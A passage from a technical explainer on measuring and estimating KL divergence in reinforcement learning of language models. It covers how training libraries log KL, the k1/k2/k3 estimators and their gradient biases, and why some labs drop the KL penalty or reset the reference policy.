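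More than 83% of positions had near-zero divergence under DAPO, and more than 98% under SimpleRL. Part of this sparsity comes from the measurement method. The sampler kept only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 70%, and the divergence was computed on what remained. It was therefore exactly zero wherever both models gave the same token more than 70%. But the changes remained sparse with other cutoffs and with estimates of the full distributions. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed far more positions, so the sparsity isn't a general feature of fine-tuning.

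On average, the divergence was highest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly toward the end. Meng and colleagues connect the early changes to choosing an approach and the late ones to formatting the answer and stopping. Individual responses were much less regular, with highly divergent positions scattered throughout.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in *ReMiT* when they colored each token of a text by how much more probable it was under a model trained with reinforcement learning than under its base model. Most tokens' probabilities had barely changed. The exceptions were often words such as "Therefore" and "So", or the "boxed" command that marks a final answer. This evidence is weaker because they inspected examples by eye and took the text from a training corpus instead of the policy's own responses.

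To find out whether the few large changes mattered, Meng and colleagues swapped tokens between the models. In the forward direction, the base model generated the response, except that the trained model supplied the token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. In the reverse direction, the models switched roles. Responses could be up to 8,000 tokens long. The counts below include only swaps that changed the token.

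| Trained model and exam | Writer | Tokens swapped per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | Base | 38 | 3.86% | 8.23% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | Trained | 29 | 5% | 25.52% | under 8.3% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | Base | 13 | 1.53% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | Trained | 31 | 4.73% | 12.71% | under 4% |
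| DAPO, AIME 2024 | Base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.23% | over 44% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | Trained | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | Base | 230 | 6.47% | 5% | over 33% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | Trained | 181 | 9.89% | 32% | under 4.5% |

With SimpleRL on AIME 2025, swapping 13 tokens per response was enough for the base model to outperform the trained model. Accuracy changed gradually as Meng and colleagues allowed more swaps, so no single token was decisive. But the base model could not have done this alone, because the procedure uses the trained model at every position to decide where to swap.

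Most of the swapped-in tokens already ranked high under the base model. At highly divergent positions, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. Under DAPO, only about 5% of these tokens had a base probability below 0.01. A token with a base probability of 0.01 can add at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, to a response's log ratio, so very large jumps at single tokens must be rare.

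These results leave open whether the few divergent positions account for most of the sequence KL. Meng and colleagues prove a bound for a mixed policy that uses the trained model's token wherever the KL between the two models exceeds ε, and the base model's token everywhere else. Its sequence KL from the trained model is at most ε times the average number of positions where the policy uses the base model's token. With ε = 0.001 and 8,000 such positions, that could still be 8 nats. Many tiny differences can add up to more KL than a few dozen large ones, even if they have little effect on accuracy.

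Meng and colleagues also tracked a DAPO run on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 200 training steps. They evaluated every checkpoint on the same text, written by the final model, so changes in length did not affect the comparison. The divergence rose throughout, fastest at the positions where it was already highest. In such a run, the average describes the typical token less well as training continues.

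Runs can also differ in how they spread their changes across token positions. When Meng and colleagues trained the 7B model with a tighter limit on how much an update could raise a token's probability, fewer positions changed, but the largest changes were bigger.

### What training libraries log as "KL"

Most teams read KL off a dashboard, where the label alone rarely shows how the software computed it. For example, TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, has a trainer for GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The trainer's source code, *grpo_trainer.py*, computes the "kl" metric as a token average. It estimates the KL at each token, adds up the estimates and divides by the number of tokens. The documentation, *GRPO Trainer*, defines the metric as the average KL between the model and the reference model, "calculated over generated completions", which a reader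 could take to mean an average over whole responses, or the sequence KL.

TRL logs the KL metric only if the weight of the KL penalty is nonzero. The default weight is zero, so a run with default settings has no KL curve.

Per-token KL can look tiny even when the sequence KL is large. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user's KL rises from about 0.0004 to 0.0006. Those values would give a sequence KL of 0.4 to 0.6 nats for 1,000-token responses and 8 to 12 nats for 20,000-token responses. Gao and colleagues needed thousands of samples or more to reach roughly the latter range with best-of-n.

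verl, an open-source library that began at ByteDance, reports a metric called "actor/ppo_kl", which is also a token average but has a different reference. It compares the current policy with the policy that generated the latest batch of responses. The value indicates how large the recent updates were, and it can stay near zero throughout a run that ends far from the initial policy.

The verl library has a separate metric, "kl_loss", for KL from the reference policy. According to *PPO GRPO GSPO DAPO的Loss计算与代码实现*, a Chinese-language guide to the code, verl combines the token values using the method the user chose for the training loss. The library offers four methods, one of which sums over each response.

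A batch of two responses shows how much the readings can differ. Suppose one response has 2,000 tokens, with token KLs that sum to 4 nats, and the other has 18,000 tokens, with token KLs that sum to 9 nats. The software pads both to 32,000 tokens.

| Method | Setting in verl | Calculation | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over each response, then average | seq-mean-token-sum | (4 + 9) / 2 | 6.5 |
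| Average over all tokens | token-mean (the default) | 13 / 20,000 | 0.00065 |
| Average within each response, then across responses | seq-mean-token-mean | (0.002 + 0.0005) / 2 | 0.00125 |
| Sum over each response, average, divide by the padded width | seq-mean-token-sum-norm | 6.5 / 32,000 | 0.0002 |

Only the first reading estimates the sequence KL, whose square root is used in the overoptimization laws. Multiplying the token average by the average length of 10,000 tokens gives the same value, 6.5. Multiplying the third reading by that length gives 12.5, which is too high because the short response has a higher KL per token and counts as much as the long one. TRL can produce the same error because each processor computes its own token average, and TRL then averages the results without weighting them by length. If the two responses were on different processors, TRL would log 0.00125 instead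 of 0.00065.

Even a correct conversion gives only an estimate. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (Lin, Zhang and Feng, 2026) points out that the variance of a response's log ratio grows with the response's length, so the estimate is noisy for long responses.

A small average KL per token doesn't imply a weak KL penalty. At each token, TRL adds β times the KL to the reward term in the loss, then averages the total over tokens. Averaging shrinks both terms equally, so their balance is roughly the same as if TRL had summed them over the response. One recipe in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* allows responses of up to 32,768 tokens and sets β to 0.001. At 0.0005 nats per token, a full-length response has a total KL of about 16 nats. The penalty then weighs about as much as 0.016 points of the standardized reward, while multiplying β by the logged average would give only half a millionth of a point.

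### Text written by tools

A policy trained as an agent writes a command, receives the output from a search engine or a program, and continues from there. The transcript contains both the policy's tokens and the tool output, which is often long.

When a record includes tool outputs, only the tokens that the policy wrote contribute to the KL. By the chain rule, the probability of the whole record is a product of factors, one for each policy token and one for each tool output. Given the same command and history, a tool returns a particular output with the same probability whichever policy issued the command, so its factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of π(y)/ρ(y) and cancels.

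Software has to mask out tokens the policy didn't write, because a language model assigns probabilities to every token in its context. Without a mask, the logged value would include how well each model predicts text such as a search engine's output. That value could change during training even if the policy's own writing did not, and it would not be a KL, since neither model generated the text. TRL multiplies its token mask by a second mask that removes tool tokens. PyTorch's reinforcement learning library lets the user choose which tokens enter the loss, from only the assistant's tokens to all of them.

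When masking excludes tool tokens from the KL, the sequence KL is the per-token KL times the number of tokens the policy wrote. Suppose an agent's record has 50,000 tokens, of which the policy wrote 5,000, with a per-token KL of 0.001 nats. The sequence KL is 5 nats, but multiplying by the full length would give 50. TRL's length metrics exclude tool tokens, so they can be used to convert its KL metric.

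Tool output adds nothing to the KL itself, but it can affect the KL indirectly because every later token of the policy depends on it. A ten-token command may bring thousands of new tokens into the context. Under the chain rule, the later KL terms then depend on how differently the two models continue from that output, even if the reference policy would rarely have issued the command.

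## Estimating KL from samples

Nobody can compute the sequence KL between two language models exactly, because its definition sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of 100 tokens. The chain rule breaks the sequence KL into KLs between next-token distributions, each of which takes a single pass over the vocabulary, but these must still be averaged over all the texts that the policy might have written up to that point. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the exact calculation is hard even for some much simpler models. Every sequence KL on a training curve is therefore an estimate from sampled responses.

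### Three common estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators, k1, k2 and k3, which are still the usual choices. They need only the probabilities that the two models assign to the sampled text. Write r for ρ(y)/π(y), the reference's probability divided by the policy's, where y can be a whole response or a single token. Then

k1 = −ln r,

k2 = (ln r)²/2,

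k3 = r − 1 − ln r.

k1 is the log ratio from the definition of KL, so its average is correct. But it is negative for any text that the policy makes less probable, which in Schulman's account is about half of the samples. k2 is never negative, and its average is close to the KL when the two models are similar.

k3 adds r − 1 to k1. Over the policy's own responses, r averages Σ π · (ρ/π) = Σ ρ = 1, so the extra term averages zero and leaves the expected value alone. It tends to be high when k1 is low, which cancels some of the noise. Statisticians call such a term a control variate. Since ln r is at most r − 1, k3 is never negative.

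For the policy (0.9, 0.1) and the reference (0.5, 0.5), whose true KL is 0.368, the estimators give:

| Estimator | Value for A | Value for B | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0.435 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.113 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.455 |

k3 has no advantage over k1 here, and its variance is even slightly higher. It does far better when the policies are close. For a policy of (0.6, 0.4), the KL is 0.020. The standard deviation of k1 is about ten times that, and the standard deviation of k3 about a quarter of it. Getting the standard error down to a tenth of the KL would take roughly 9,700 samples with k1 and eight with k3.

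The advantage fades because k3 always adds r − 1 with a weight of one. At (0.9, 0.1), a weight of 0.49 would make both values 0.368, so k3 corrects about twice as much as it should. Schulman chose a weight of one because the best weight depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate, while a weight of one guarantees that the estimate is never negative.

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true KL for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. At a true KL of 0.5, it was 2 times for k1, 1.73 for k2 and 1.7 for k3. The direction of k2's error depends on the distributions. It was 25% too high on average in Schulman's test at a true KL of 0.5, but it is 23% too low in the two-response example.

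### Noise over long responses

Most software applies these estimators token by token. Summing k1 over a response's tokens gives the response's log ratio. The sample code in the RLHF Book lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* estimates KL this way.

The variance of this log ratio can be estimated from the KL. When the two models differ only slightly at a token, the average of k2 is close to the KL, so the average squared log ratio is about twice the KL. The random deviations at different tokens are uncorrelated, so their variances add. If the total KL doesn't vary much from response to response, the log ratio of a whole response has a variance of about twice the sequence KL.

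At a sequence KL of 20 nats, the KL estimate from one response has a standard deviation of about 6.3 nats, and the average over 256 responses has a standard error of about 0.4 nats. At a KL of 0.2 nats, the estimate from one response has a standard deviation of 0.63 nats. Longer responses have more noise in nats, but the noise is smaller relative to the KL.

k2 and k3 behave badly if one applies them to whole responses instead of tokens. Suppose the log ratio of a response is normally distributed with a mean of 20 nats and a variance of 40. k2 then averages 220 nats. k3 is correct in theory, but r has a standard deviation of about e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. That figure comes almost entirely from responses so rare that no realistic batch contains one. For the responses in an ordinary batch, r is practically zero, which leaves k3 = k1 − 1. The usual estimate is then about one nat too low,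 and a very rare batch would give an astronomically high one.

The variance of k3 can also be infinite. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens when the policy and the reference are both normal distributions and the reference's variance is at least twice the policy's.

Applying k3 token by token is much safer because most next-token distributions barely change, but it can still produce spikes. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.5 under the reference and 0.001 under the trained policy, and the policy samples it. Then r is 500 and k3 is 493 nats, while k1 is −6.2 nats. In a batch of 256 responses, this one token raises the k3 estimate of the sequence KL by 1.9 nats.

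### Using the whole next-token distribution

All three estimators ignore the tokens that the policy could have written but didn't. Amini and colleagues keep the sampled text as context, compute the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at every position, and add up the results. They call this a Rao–Blackwellized estimator, after a statistical theorem about reducing variance by averaging out part of the randomness. Its expected value is the sequence KL, it can't be negative, and its variance is never higher than that of k1.

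In the two-token response from the discussion of the chain rule, the models differ by 0.368 nats at the first token. At the second token, they agree after A and differ by 0.368 nats after B. The Rao–Blackwellized estimate is 0.368 if the first token is A and 0.736 if it is B. It averages 0.405, the correct value, with a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.59 for k1. The remaining noise comes from variation in which contexts the policy visits.

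Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on GPT-2, which they had fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. They took 512 prompts of a few tokens each, generated 4,000 responses per prompt, and measured how much each estimate varied when computed from only a few of those responses. They used the version of k3 for whole responses.

| Estimator | Average (nats) | Standard deviation, 1 response per prompt | Variance, 1 response per prompt | Standard deviation, 10 responses per prompt |
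|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.026 | 0.05 |
| k3 | 6.28 | 2.54 | 6.5 | 0.79 |
| Rao–Blackwellized | 6.76 | 0.11 | 0.012 | 0.03 |

The result for k1 agrees with the rule that the variance is about twice the KL. For one response per prompt, the rule predicts a standard error of √(2 × 6.76/512) = 0.16. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator roughly halved the variance, about as much as doubling the number of responses would. Choosing the best weight for r − 1 from 1,000 samples did not measurably improve on k1.

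k3 came out 0.48 nats too low. Amini and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability in computing r. Missing the rare responses with a very large r would also lower it, by up to one nat. They did find that such responses caused the high variance. These were mostly negative reviews, which GPT-2 had often written before the fine-tuning and now hardly ever wrote.

The better estimator takes more memory than k1 because it uses the full distribution at every position. For a response of 20,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, it uses 3 billion probabilities from each model, while k1 uses 20,000. It doesn't need extra passes through the models, since they compute the full distributions anyway, and software can reduce the memory needed by processing the positions in chunks.

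Reducing the noise also helped in training. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each of two gradient estimators, one based on k1 and one Rao–Blackwellized, using penalty weights between 0.01 and 0.1. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76% came from the Rao–Blackwellized group. Among those with a KL below 5 nats, the share was 95%.

### A correct estimate with the wrong gradient

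A training library can report KL correctly and still push the policy in the wrong direction. The model's weights affect the KL through both the log ratio of each response and how often the policy produces that response. If the KL estimate is part of the loss, the software differentiates it with the sampled text held fixed, so the gradient accounts only for the change in the log ratios.

In the two-response example, let a be the probability of A. At a = 0.9, the slope of the KL with respect to a is ln(0.9/0.5) − ln(0.1/0.5) = 2.20, and a correct penalty pushes a down in proportion to this slope. With k1 in the loss, the slope is 1/0.9 when the sample is A and −1/0.1 when it is B, which averages to 0.9/0.9 − 0.1/0.1 = 0. So although k1 is an unbiased estimate of the KL, using it as a loss adds noise to the gradient and applies no penalty on average.

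*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) proves that this holds for any pair of distributions. It also shows that k2, the only biased estimator of the three, has the correct average gradient when it is used in the loss. The average gradient of k3 is that of the KL with the reference first, which is 4.44 in the example.

The alternative is to put the estimate in the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did when they subtracted β · ln(π/ρ). The software then treats the estimate as a fixed score for the sampled response. Using k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, and Liu and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to using k2 in the loss. Using k3 in the reward gives a slope of −2.25, which has the wrong sign. k3 is highest for B, which the policy already produces too rarely, so penalizing high values of k3 makes B even rarer.

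Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with penalty weights from 0.05 to 1 and responses of at most 1,024 tokens.

| Estimator and place | Slope in the example (correct: 2.20) | Training in the experiments of Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 2.20 | Stable |
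| k1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| k2 in the loss | 2.20 | Not tested |
| k3 in the reward | −2.25 | Partial or complete collapse at every penalty weight |
| k3 in the loss | 4.44 | Stable |

k3 in the loss is the form that GRPO uses. It trained stably, but k1 in the reward gave better models. At a penalty weight of 0.05, the average relative improvement for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training domain. For Llama the larger gain was on mathematics, at 16% against 4%. The advantage of the correct gradient was consistent, then, but where it showed up depended on the model.

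Liu and colleagues explain that the two stable forms weight samples differently. The correct gradient weights each sample by −ln r, while k3 in the loss weights it by 1 − r. These weights are nearly equal when r is close to one. For a token that the policy has made 1,000 times as probable as the reference does, the correct weight is 6.9, but k3 gives only 0.999. For one it has made 1,000 times less probable, the correct weight is −6.9, and k3 gives −999. So k3 does little to limit further increases in the probability of the tokens that training has favored most, and an occasional rare token can produce a very large gradient. In runs of about 200 steps on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues found that k2 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did.

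How much this matters depends on the distance from the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and plotted reward against sequence KL. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the correct gradient and k3 in the loss produced similar curves. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL between them, which started out large. The correct gradient reduced this KL steadily, while k3 in the loss made little progress. They suspected that long reinforcement learning runs might also reveal a difference, but did not test this. The main comparison by Shah and colleagues lasted only 250 steps.

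A loss that handles each token separately introduces a second error, because it ignores how the choice of a token determines which contexts come next. The models may disagree more in some contexts than in others. In the two-token example, writing B leads to another 0.368 nats of KL. The correct slope for the probability of A is therefore 2.20 − 0.37 = 1.83, but a token-level loss gives 2.20. In the imitation experiment, including the effect on later tokens reduced the KL faster than the best token-level loss did.

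Libraries can report the value of one KL estimator and use the gradient of another. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes an option in verl called k3+, which reports the value of k3 and uses the gradient of k2.

### Samples from a different policy

The estimators assume that the current policy wrote the samples. In practice a slightly older version often did, because laboratories generate a large batch and then update the model several times, or generate text and train in parallel. If an old policy π′ wrote the samples, k1 averages

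KL(π′ ‖ ρ) − KL(π′ ‖ π).

Suppose the policy was (0.7, 0.3) when it generated the samples and is now (0.9, 0.1). The true KL is 0.368, but k1 averages 0.082 − 0.154 = −0.071. More samples don't help, because this is already the average over infinitely many samples. k3 averages 0.818 on the same samples, more than twice the true value. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 on text from another source is still a nonnegative divergence but doesn't estimate KL in either direction.

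Such a large step between sampling and measurement would be unusual. For small steps, the second term in the formula is negligible, and k1 approximately gives the KL of the old policy. The d value plotted for a point is then the one the run had a few updates earlier. k3 stays closer to the current KL because its errors partly cancel.

Multiplying each estimate by the importance weight, π/π′, corrects for stale samples. In the example, the weight is 1.29 for A and 0.33 for B, and k1 and k3 both average 0.368 again after weighting. For a whole response, the weight is the product of the ratios at every token, which becomes very noisy. If the log of each ratio varies by 0.01, the log of the product varies by about 1.4 over 20,000 tokens, so weights typically differ by a factor of four.

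DeepSeek applied the correction one token at a time in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), multiplying k3 at each token by that token's importance weight. This keeps the noise manageable and also repairs the gradient. Differentiating the weight adds k3 to the old coefficient, 1 − r, and

(r − 1 − ln r) + (1 − r) = −ln r,

which is the correct coefficient. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same result for fresh samples, where the weight equals one but still contributes to the gradient. As *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains, the gradient of ordinary k3 grows without limit when the policy's probability falls far below the reference's. With the weight included, a token that the policy makes 1,000 times less probable gets a coefficient of −6.9 instead of −999.

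The token-level correction is incomplete because it adjusts for the choice of the next token but not for the text before it, which still comes from the old policy. Shah and colleagues note that none of the four combinations they tested gives an unbiased gradient on stale samples. Even so, when they trained on samples 5 to 20 updates old, runs with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss were stable, while runs without a KL penalty were not.

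Samples can come from a different policy than the one being trained, even when both use the same weights. Laboratories usually generate text with one program and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities. The problem is worse for models that route each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts, because a tiny numerical difference can change which experts are selected. DeepSeek-V3.2 records the routing during sampling and uses the same routing in training, according to *(모델 요약) DeepSeek-V3.2*, a Korean summary.

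The effect on KL depends on which program supplies the probabilities. If the training program computes both π and ρ, small random differences between the programs have little effect on the average. But if the software takes the policy's probabilities from the sampling program and the reference's from the training program, the estimate includes the KL between the two programs. If that KL were 0.0005 nats per token and responses were 20,000 tokens long, the estimate would be 10 nats, or d = 3.2, before the first update.

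Truncated sampling creates another mismatch. Many samplers discard unlikely tokens, for example by keeping only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. With a policy of (0.9, 0.1), this sampler always samples A. If the software computes the estimates from the untruncated probabilities, k1 is always 0.588 and k3 is always 0.143, although the policy's true KL is 0.368.

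Using the truncated probabilities helps k1 but not k3. The policy is then (1, 0), and its KL from the reference is ln 2, or 0.693. k1 gives exactly this value, but k3 gives 0.193 because the average of r is no longer one. The reference still puts half of its probability on a response that the sampler never produces. Liu and colleagues obtain the same two numbers for a policy uniform from 0 to 1 and a reference uniform from 0 to 2. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists a stability measure called "Keep Sampling Mask", which applies the sampler's truncation in training too.

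### Rounding errors

Early in a run, the policy and the reference are nearly equal, so the estimators subtract numbers that agree in almost every digit. Amos (2026) worked out where such calculations fail in *On Numerical Issues of Divergences Between Nearly Equal Distributions*. Software usually computes the two log-probabilities separately before subtracting them, and with 32-bit numbers, a log ratio of 10⁻⁸ can disappear because both round to the same value. Even if the log ratio is accurate, rounding can erase the k3 estimate, which is the small difference between r − 1 and ln r.

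Amos recommends subtracting the models' raw scores for the token before normalizing them, and computing k3 from a series expansion when the log ratio is small. The 32-bit errors hardly matter for d, because an error of 10⁻⁷ at every token adds up to at most 0.002 nats over 20,000 tokens.

Lower-precision formats, which are common in training, make rounding errors larger, so the errors matter even when the policies are further apart. Suppose rounding adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03 to the log ratio at each token. The errors average out in k1, but in k2 and k3 positive and negative errors both raise the estimate, by half the error's variance, or 0.00045 nats per token. Over 20,000 tokens, this adds 9 nats. Amos examined only the arithmetic and did not measure how large such errors are in real training runs.

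### From errors in KL to errors in d

Taking the square root halves relative errors, so a KL that is 10% too high gives a d that is about 5% too high. It also makes the sampling noise the same size at every KL. With N responses, k1 has a standard error of about √(2·KL/N). Dividing this by 2d, the rate at which KL changes with d, gives an error in d of 1/√(2N). For 256 responses the error is 0.044, small compared with the d of 3.2 that best-of-n reached in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

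The approximation fails near the start of a run. At a true KL of 0.005 nats, the average of k1 over 256 responses is negative about one time in five, which leaves d undefined.

More samples reduce this noise but not systematic errors. The table gives the direction of each systematic error in d when software sums k1 or k3 over the tokens of each response. The correct value is the d of the current policy without truncation, as the training program computes it.

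| Source of error | d from k1 | d from k3 |
|---|---|---|
| Too few responses | Noise | Noise, with occasional upward spikes |
| Stale samples while the policy moves away from the reference | Too low | Nearly correct for small steps, can be too high for large ones |
| Truncated sampling, with untruncated probabilities | Too high if training favored the tokens that remain | Usually too low |
| Policy's probabilities from the sampling program, reference's from the training program | Too high | Too high |
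| Random rounding errors in the log ratios | Noise | Too high |

k2 has an additional error, in either direction, at tokens where the two models differ strongly. Applying k3 to whole responses usually makes the KL up to one nat too low, which lowers d from 4.47 to 4.36 at 20 nats but from 1.41 to 1.00 at 2 nats.

A biased gradient changes the policy that training produces, so two runs with the same nominal penalty weight can end up at different values of d if one has k1 in the reward and the other has k3 in the loss. An accurate estimator still gives the correct d for each policy.

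## Runs that drop the KL penalty or reset the reference

Since 2025, many labs have trained reasoning models without a KL penalty. Others have kept the penalty but replaced its reference policy several times during a run. A run without the penalty may have no KL curve, and replacing the reference returns the curve to zero even though it doesn't change the policy.

### Why laboratories dropped the penalty

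*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe for long mathematical reasoning from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes the KL penalty. It argues that the restriction is unnecessary because RLHF tries to adjust a model's behavior without moving it far, whereas a model that learns long chains of reasoning can end up far from its initial policy. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing the penalty.

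The argument for dropping the penalty is incomplete, because a large divergence shows only that a penalty would have constrained the policy, not that the constraint would have hurt performance. DAPO's step-by-step comparison doesn't measure the effect of removing the penalty. It shows accuracy on AIME 2024 rising from 30% with plain GRPO to 50%, and attributes the gain to five other changes.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO, gives a better reason for dropping the KL penalty. Unlike a learned reward model, a rule that checks the final answer has no training data, so it doesn't become less reliable as the policy moves away from the reference. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference policy, and it may improve performance.

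This reasoning rules out one cause of overoptimization but not another. A checker that accepts certain wrong answers will accept them from any policy. The initial policy may almost never write them, but training can still make them common, and a KL penalty would slightly discourage this.

The Chinese lab Zhipu AI left the KL term out of GRPO in *GLM-4.5* (2025) without giving a reason. In *GLM-5* (2026), it removed the term from the reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". Judge models produced some of that stage's pass/fail rewards, so the argument about rule-based checkers applies only partly. The *Olmo 3* training objective also has no KL term.

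The RLHF Book lecture lists more examples from 2026. Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. Tests of TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, compared training with and without the penalty. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe sets the penalty's weight to zero. This comparison is stronger evidence than a general argument, though it covers only one recipe.

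According to the lecture, instability in such agents comes mainly from a mismatch between the policy that generates the text and the policy being trained, rather than from distance from the initial policy. TMax had no instabilities below 5 assistant turns, and they increased beyond 10. GLM-5 handles the mismatch by ignoring any token whose probabilities under the generating and training programs differ by more than a factor of two. That rule does not limit how far the policy can move over a whole run.

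### Why others kept it

NVIDIA kept a KL penalty in the training described in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which took about 16,000 GPU hours and covered mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The researchers thought DAPO's argument against the penalty applied mainly to base models without supervised fine-tuning, whereas their initial policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, could already write coherent reasoning. They found that a penalty made training more stable and slowed entropy collapse, in which the policy settles on too narrow a set of responses to keep learning. Raising the sampling temperature only delayed the collapse.

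Their penalty weight was 0.0001. At that weight, a sequence KL of 100 nats lowers a response's standardized reward by 0.01 points, which is too little to prevent a change that clearly raises the reward. The penalty could still limit changes that don't affect the reward, since nothing else in the objective counteracts them. By 2026, NVIDIA had also done five runs on expert-built tasks without a penalty.

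*GUI-Libra* (2026) gives a different reason for a KL penalty. It trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, using a reward that can verify only some of the acceptable actions. It compared 7-billion-parameter models trained with penalty weights of 0 and 0.005, and entropy dropped sharply without the penalty. Across all checkpoints, offline scores, which are measured on recorded steps, had a correlation of 0.76 with success in live tasks. The correlation was significantly stronger among checkpoints trained with a penalty. A team that selects checkpoints by offline scores could therefore benefit from the penalty even if the penalty doesn't raise those scores.

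### What an unpenalized run records

Gao and colleagues left the KL penalty out of most of their runs because it widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Because their reinforcement learning law describes unpenalized runs, the lack of a penalty is not in itself a reason to distrust KL as a measure of optimization.

The policy is still restrained when the KL penalty's weight is zero. PPO discourages large departures from a recent version of the policy, and Gao and colleagues note that this makes KL from the initial policy grow much more slowly. It also seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, which they could not explain. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, cited in the RLHF Book lecture, found a further restraint in reinforcement learning itself, which tends toward the policies closest in KL to the original among those that solve a new task.

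Many unpenalized runs never measure KL. Dropping the penalty saves memory and computation only if the software stops running the reference policy, which it needs to compute KL. TRL, for example, doesn't record KL at its default penalty weight of zero. Without KL, the team loses a warning sign for bugs and can't apply the overoptimization laws, which are stated in terms of KL.

The KL curve can be recovered later from saved checkpoints. Each checkpoint generates its own responses to a fixed set of prompts, and the initial policy computes the probabilities of the same text. Scoring text from the final policy instead would not measure each checkpoint's divergence from the initial policy.

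Some software records KL without penalizing it. The lecture shows public logs from a GRPO run on the base model OLMo-2-7B, trained with β = 0 for about a million responses. The reward climbs, while KL from the reference rises at first and then fluctuates, a shape Lambert calls healthy.

In the runs of Gao and colleagues, KL rose throughout training, so each value of d corresponded to a single point in the run. When KL both rises and falls, a run can pass through the same d several times with different rewards. The law R(d) can't describe that part of the run, because it gives only one reward for each d.

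The lecture doesn't give the KL of the OLMo-2 run in nats, and *DAPO* doesn't attach a number to its statement that reasoning models diverge significantly. It is possible, however, to calculate how much KL the gains in accuracy require. In the token-swapping experiments of Meng and colleagues, the base model solved 8.23% of AIME 2024 problems and the DAPO model 44.8%. If the success rate rose equally on every problem, this would take at least

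0.448 × ln(0.448/0.0823) + 0.552 × ln(0.552/0.9177) = 0.48 nats.

Uneven gains raise the minimum KL, because problems that the base model almost never solves require more. In an experiment for *GLM-4.5*, the second stage of training used problems that the model had failed in all 8 attempts but solved at least once in 512. Raising the success rate on a problem from 1 in 512 to 100% requires at least 6.2 nats. If the reported KL for a run on such problems is hundreds of nats, most of it comes from changes that a higher pass rate does not strictly require, such as different wording or longer reasoning.

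### How a reference reset works

A run with reference resets proceeds as follows:

1. The software makes a frozen copy of the initial policy to serve as the reference.
2. Training raises the reward while penalizing KL from this copy.
3. After a fixed number of steps, or when progress stalls, the software replaces the frozen copy with a copy of the current policy.
4. Training continues with the new reference, sometimes after clearing the optimizer's state, which includes running averages of past gradients.

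The reset in step 3 doesn't change the policy. KL from the reference drops to zero, and so does the gradient of the penalty, because KL is at its minimum when the two policies are identical. The gradient becomes nonzero again only as the policy moves away from its new reference.

DeepSeek reset the reference on a fixed schedule. For a smaller version of R1-Zero based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, *DeepSeek-R1* specifies a penalty weight of 0.001 and a new reference every 400 steps. R1-Zero had the same interval, so its 10,400 steps used 26 references in turn.

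NVIDIA instead reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving, or after sudden rises in KL. *Scaling Up RL* explains that the KL term can come to dominate the loss as training goes on, making the policy updates smaller. However, the term's share of the loss doesn't reliably show how much it affects the updates, because GRPO subtracts each group's average reward, so the reward part of the loss averages close to zero even when it causes large updates. NVIDIA also estimated KL with k3, which a single unlikely token can raise sharply, so some of the sudden rises may not have reflected a real change in the policy.

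Validation scores worsened toward the end of the first run and improved again in the second, which began with a reset and otherwise used the same setup. This suggests that the reset helped, but the improvement can't be attributed to the new reference alone. NVIDIA's hard resets also cleared the optimizer's state, and several later ones coincided with new data, a different reward or more responses per prompt.

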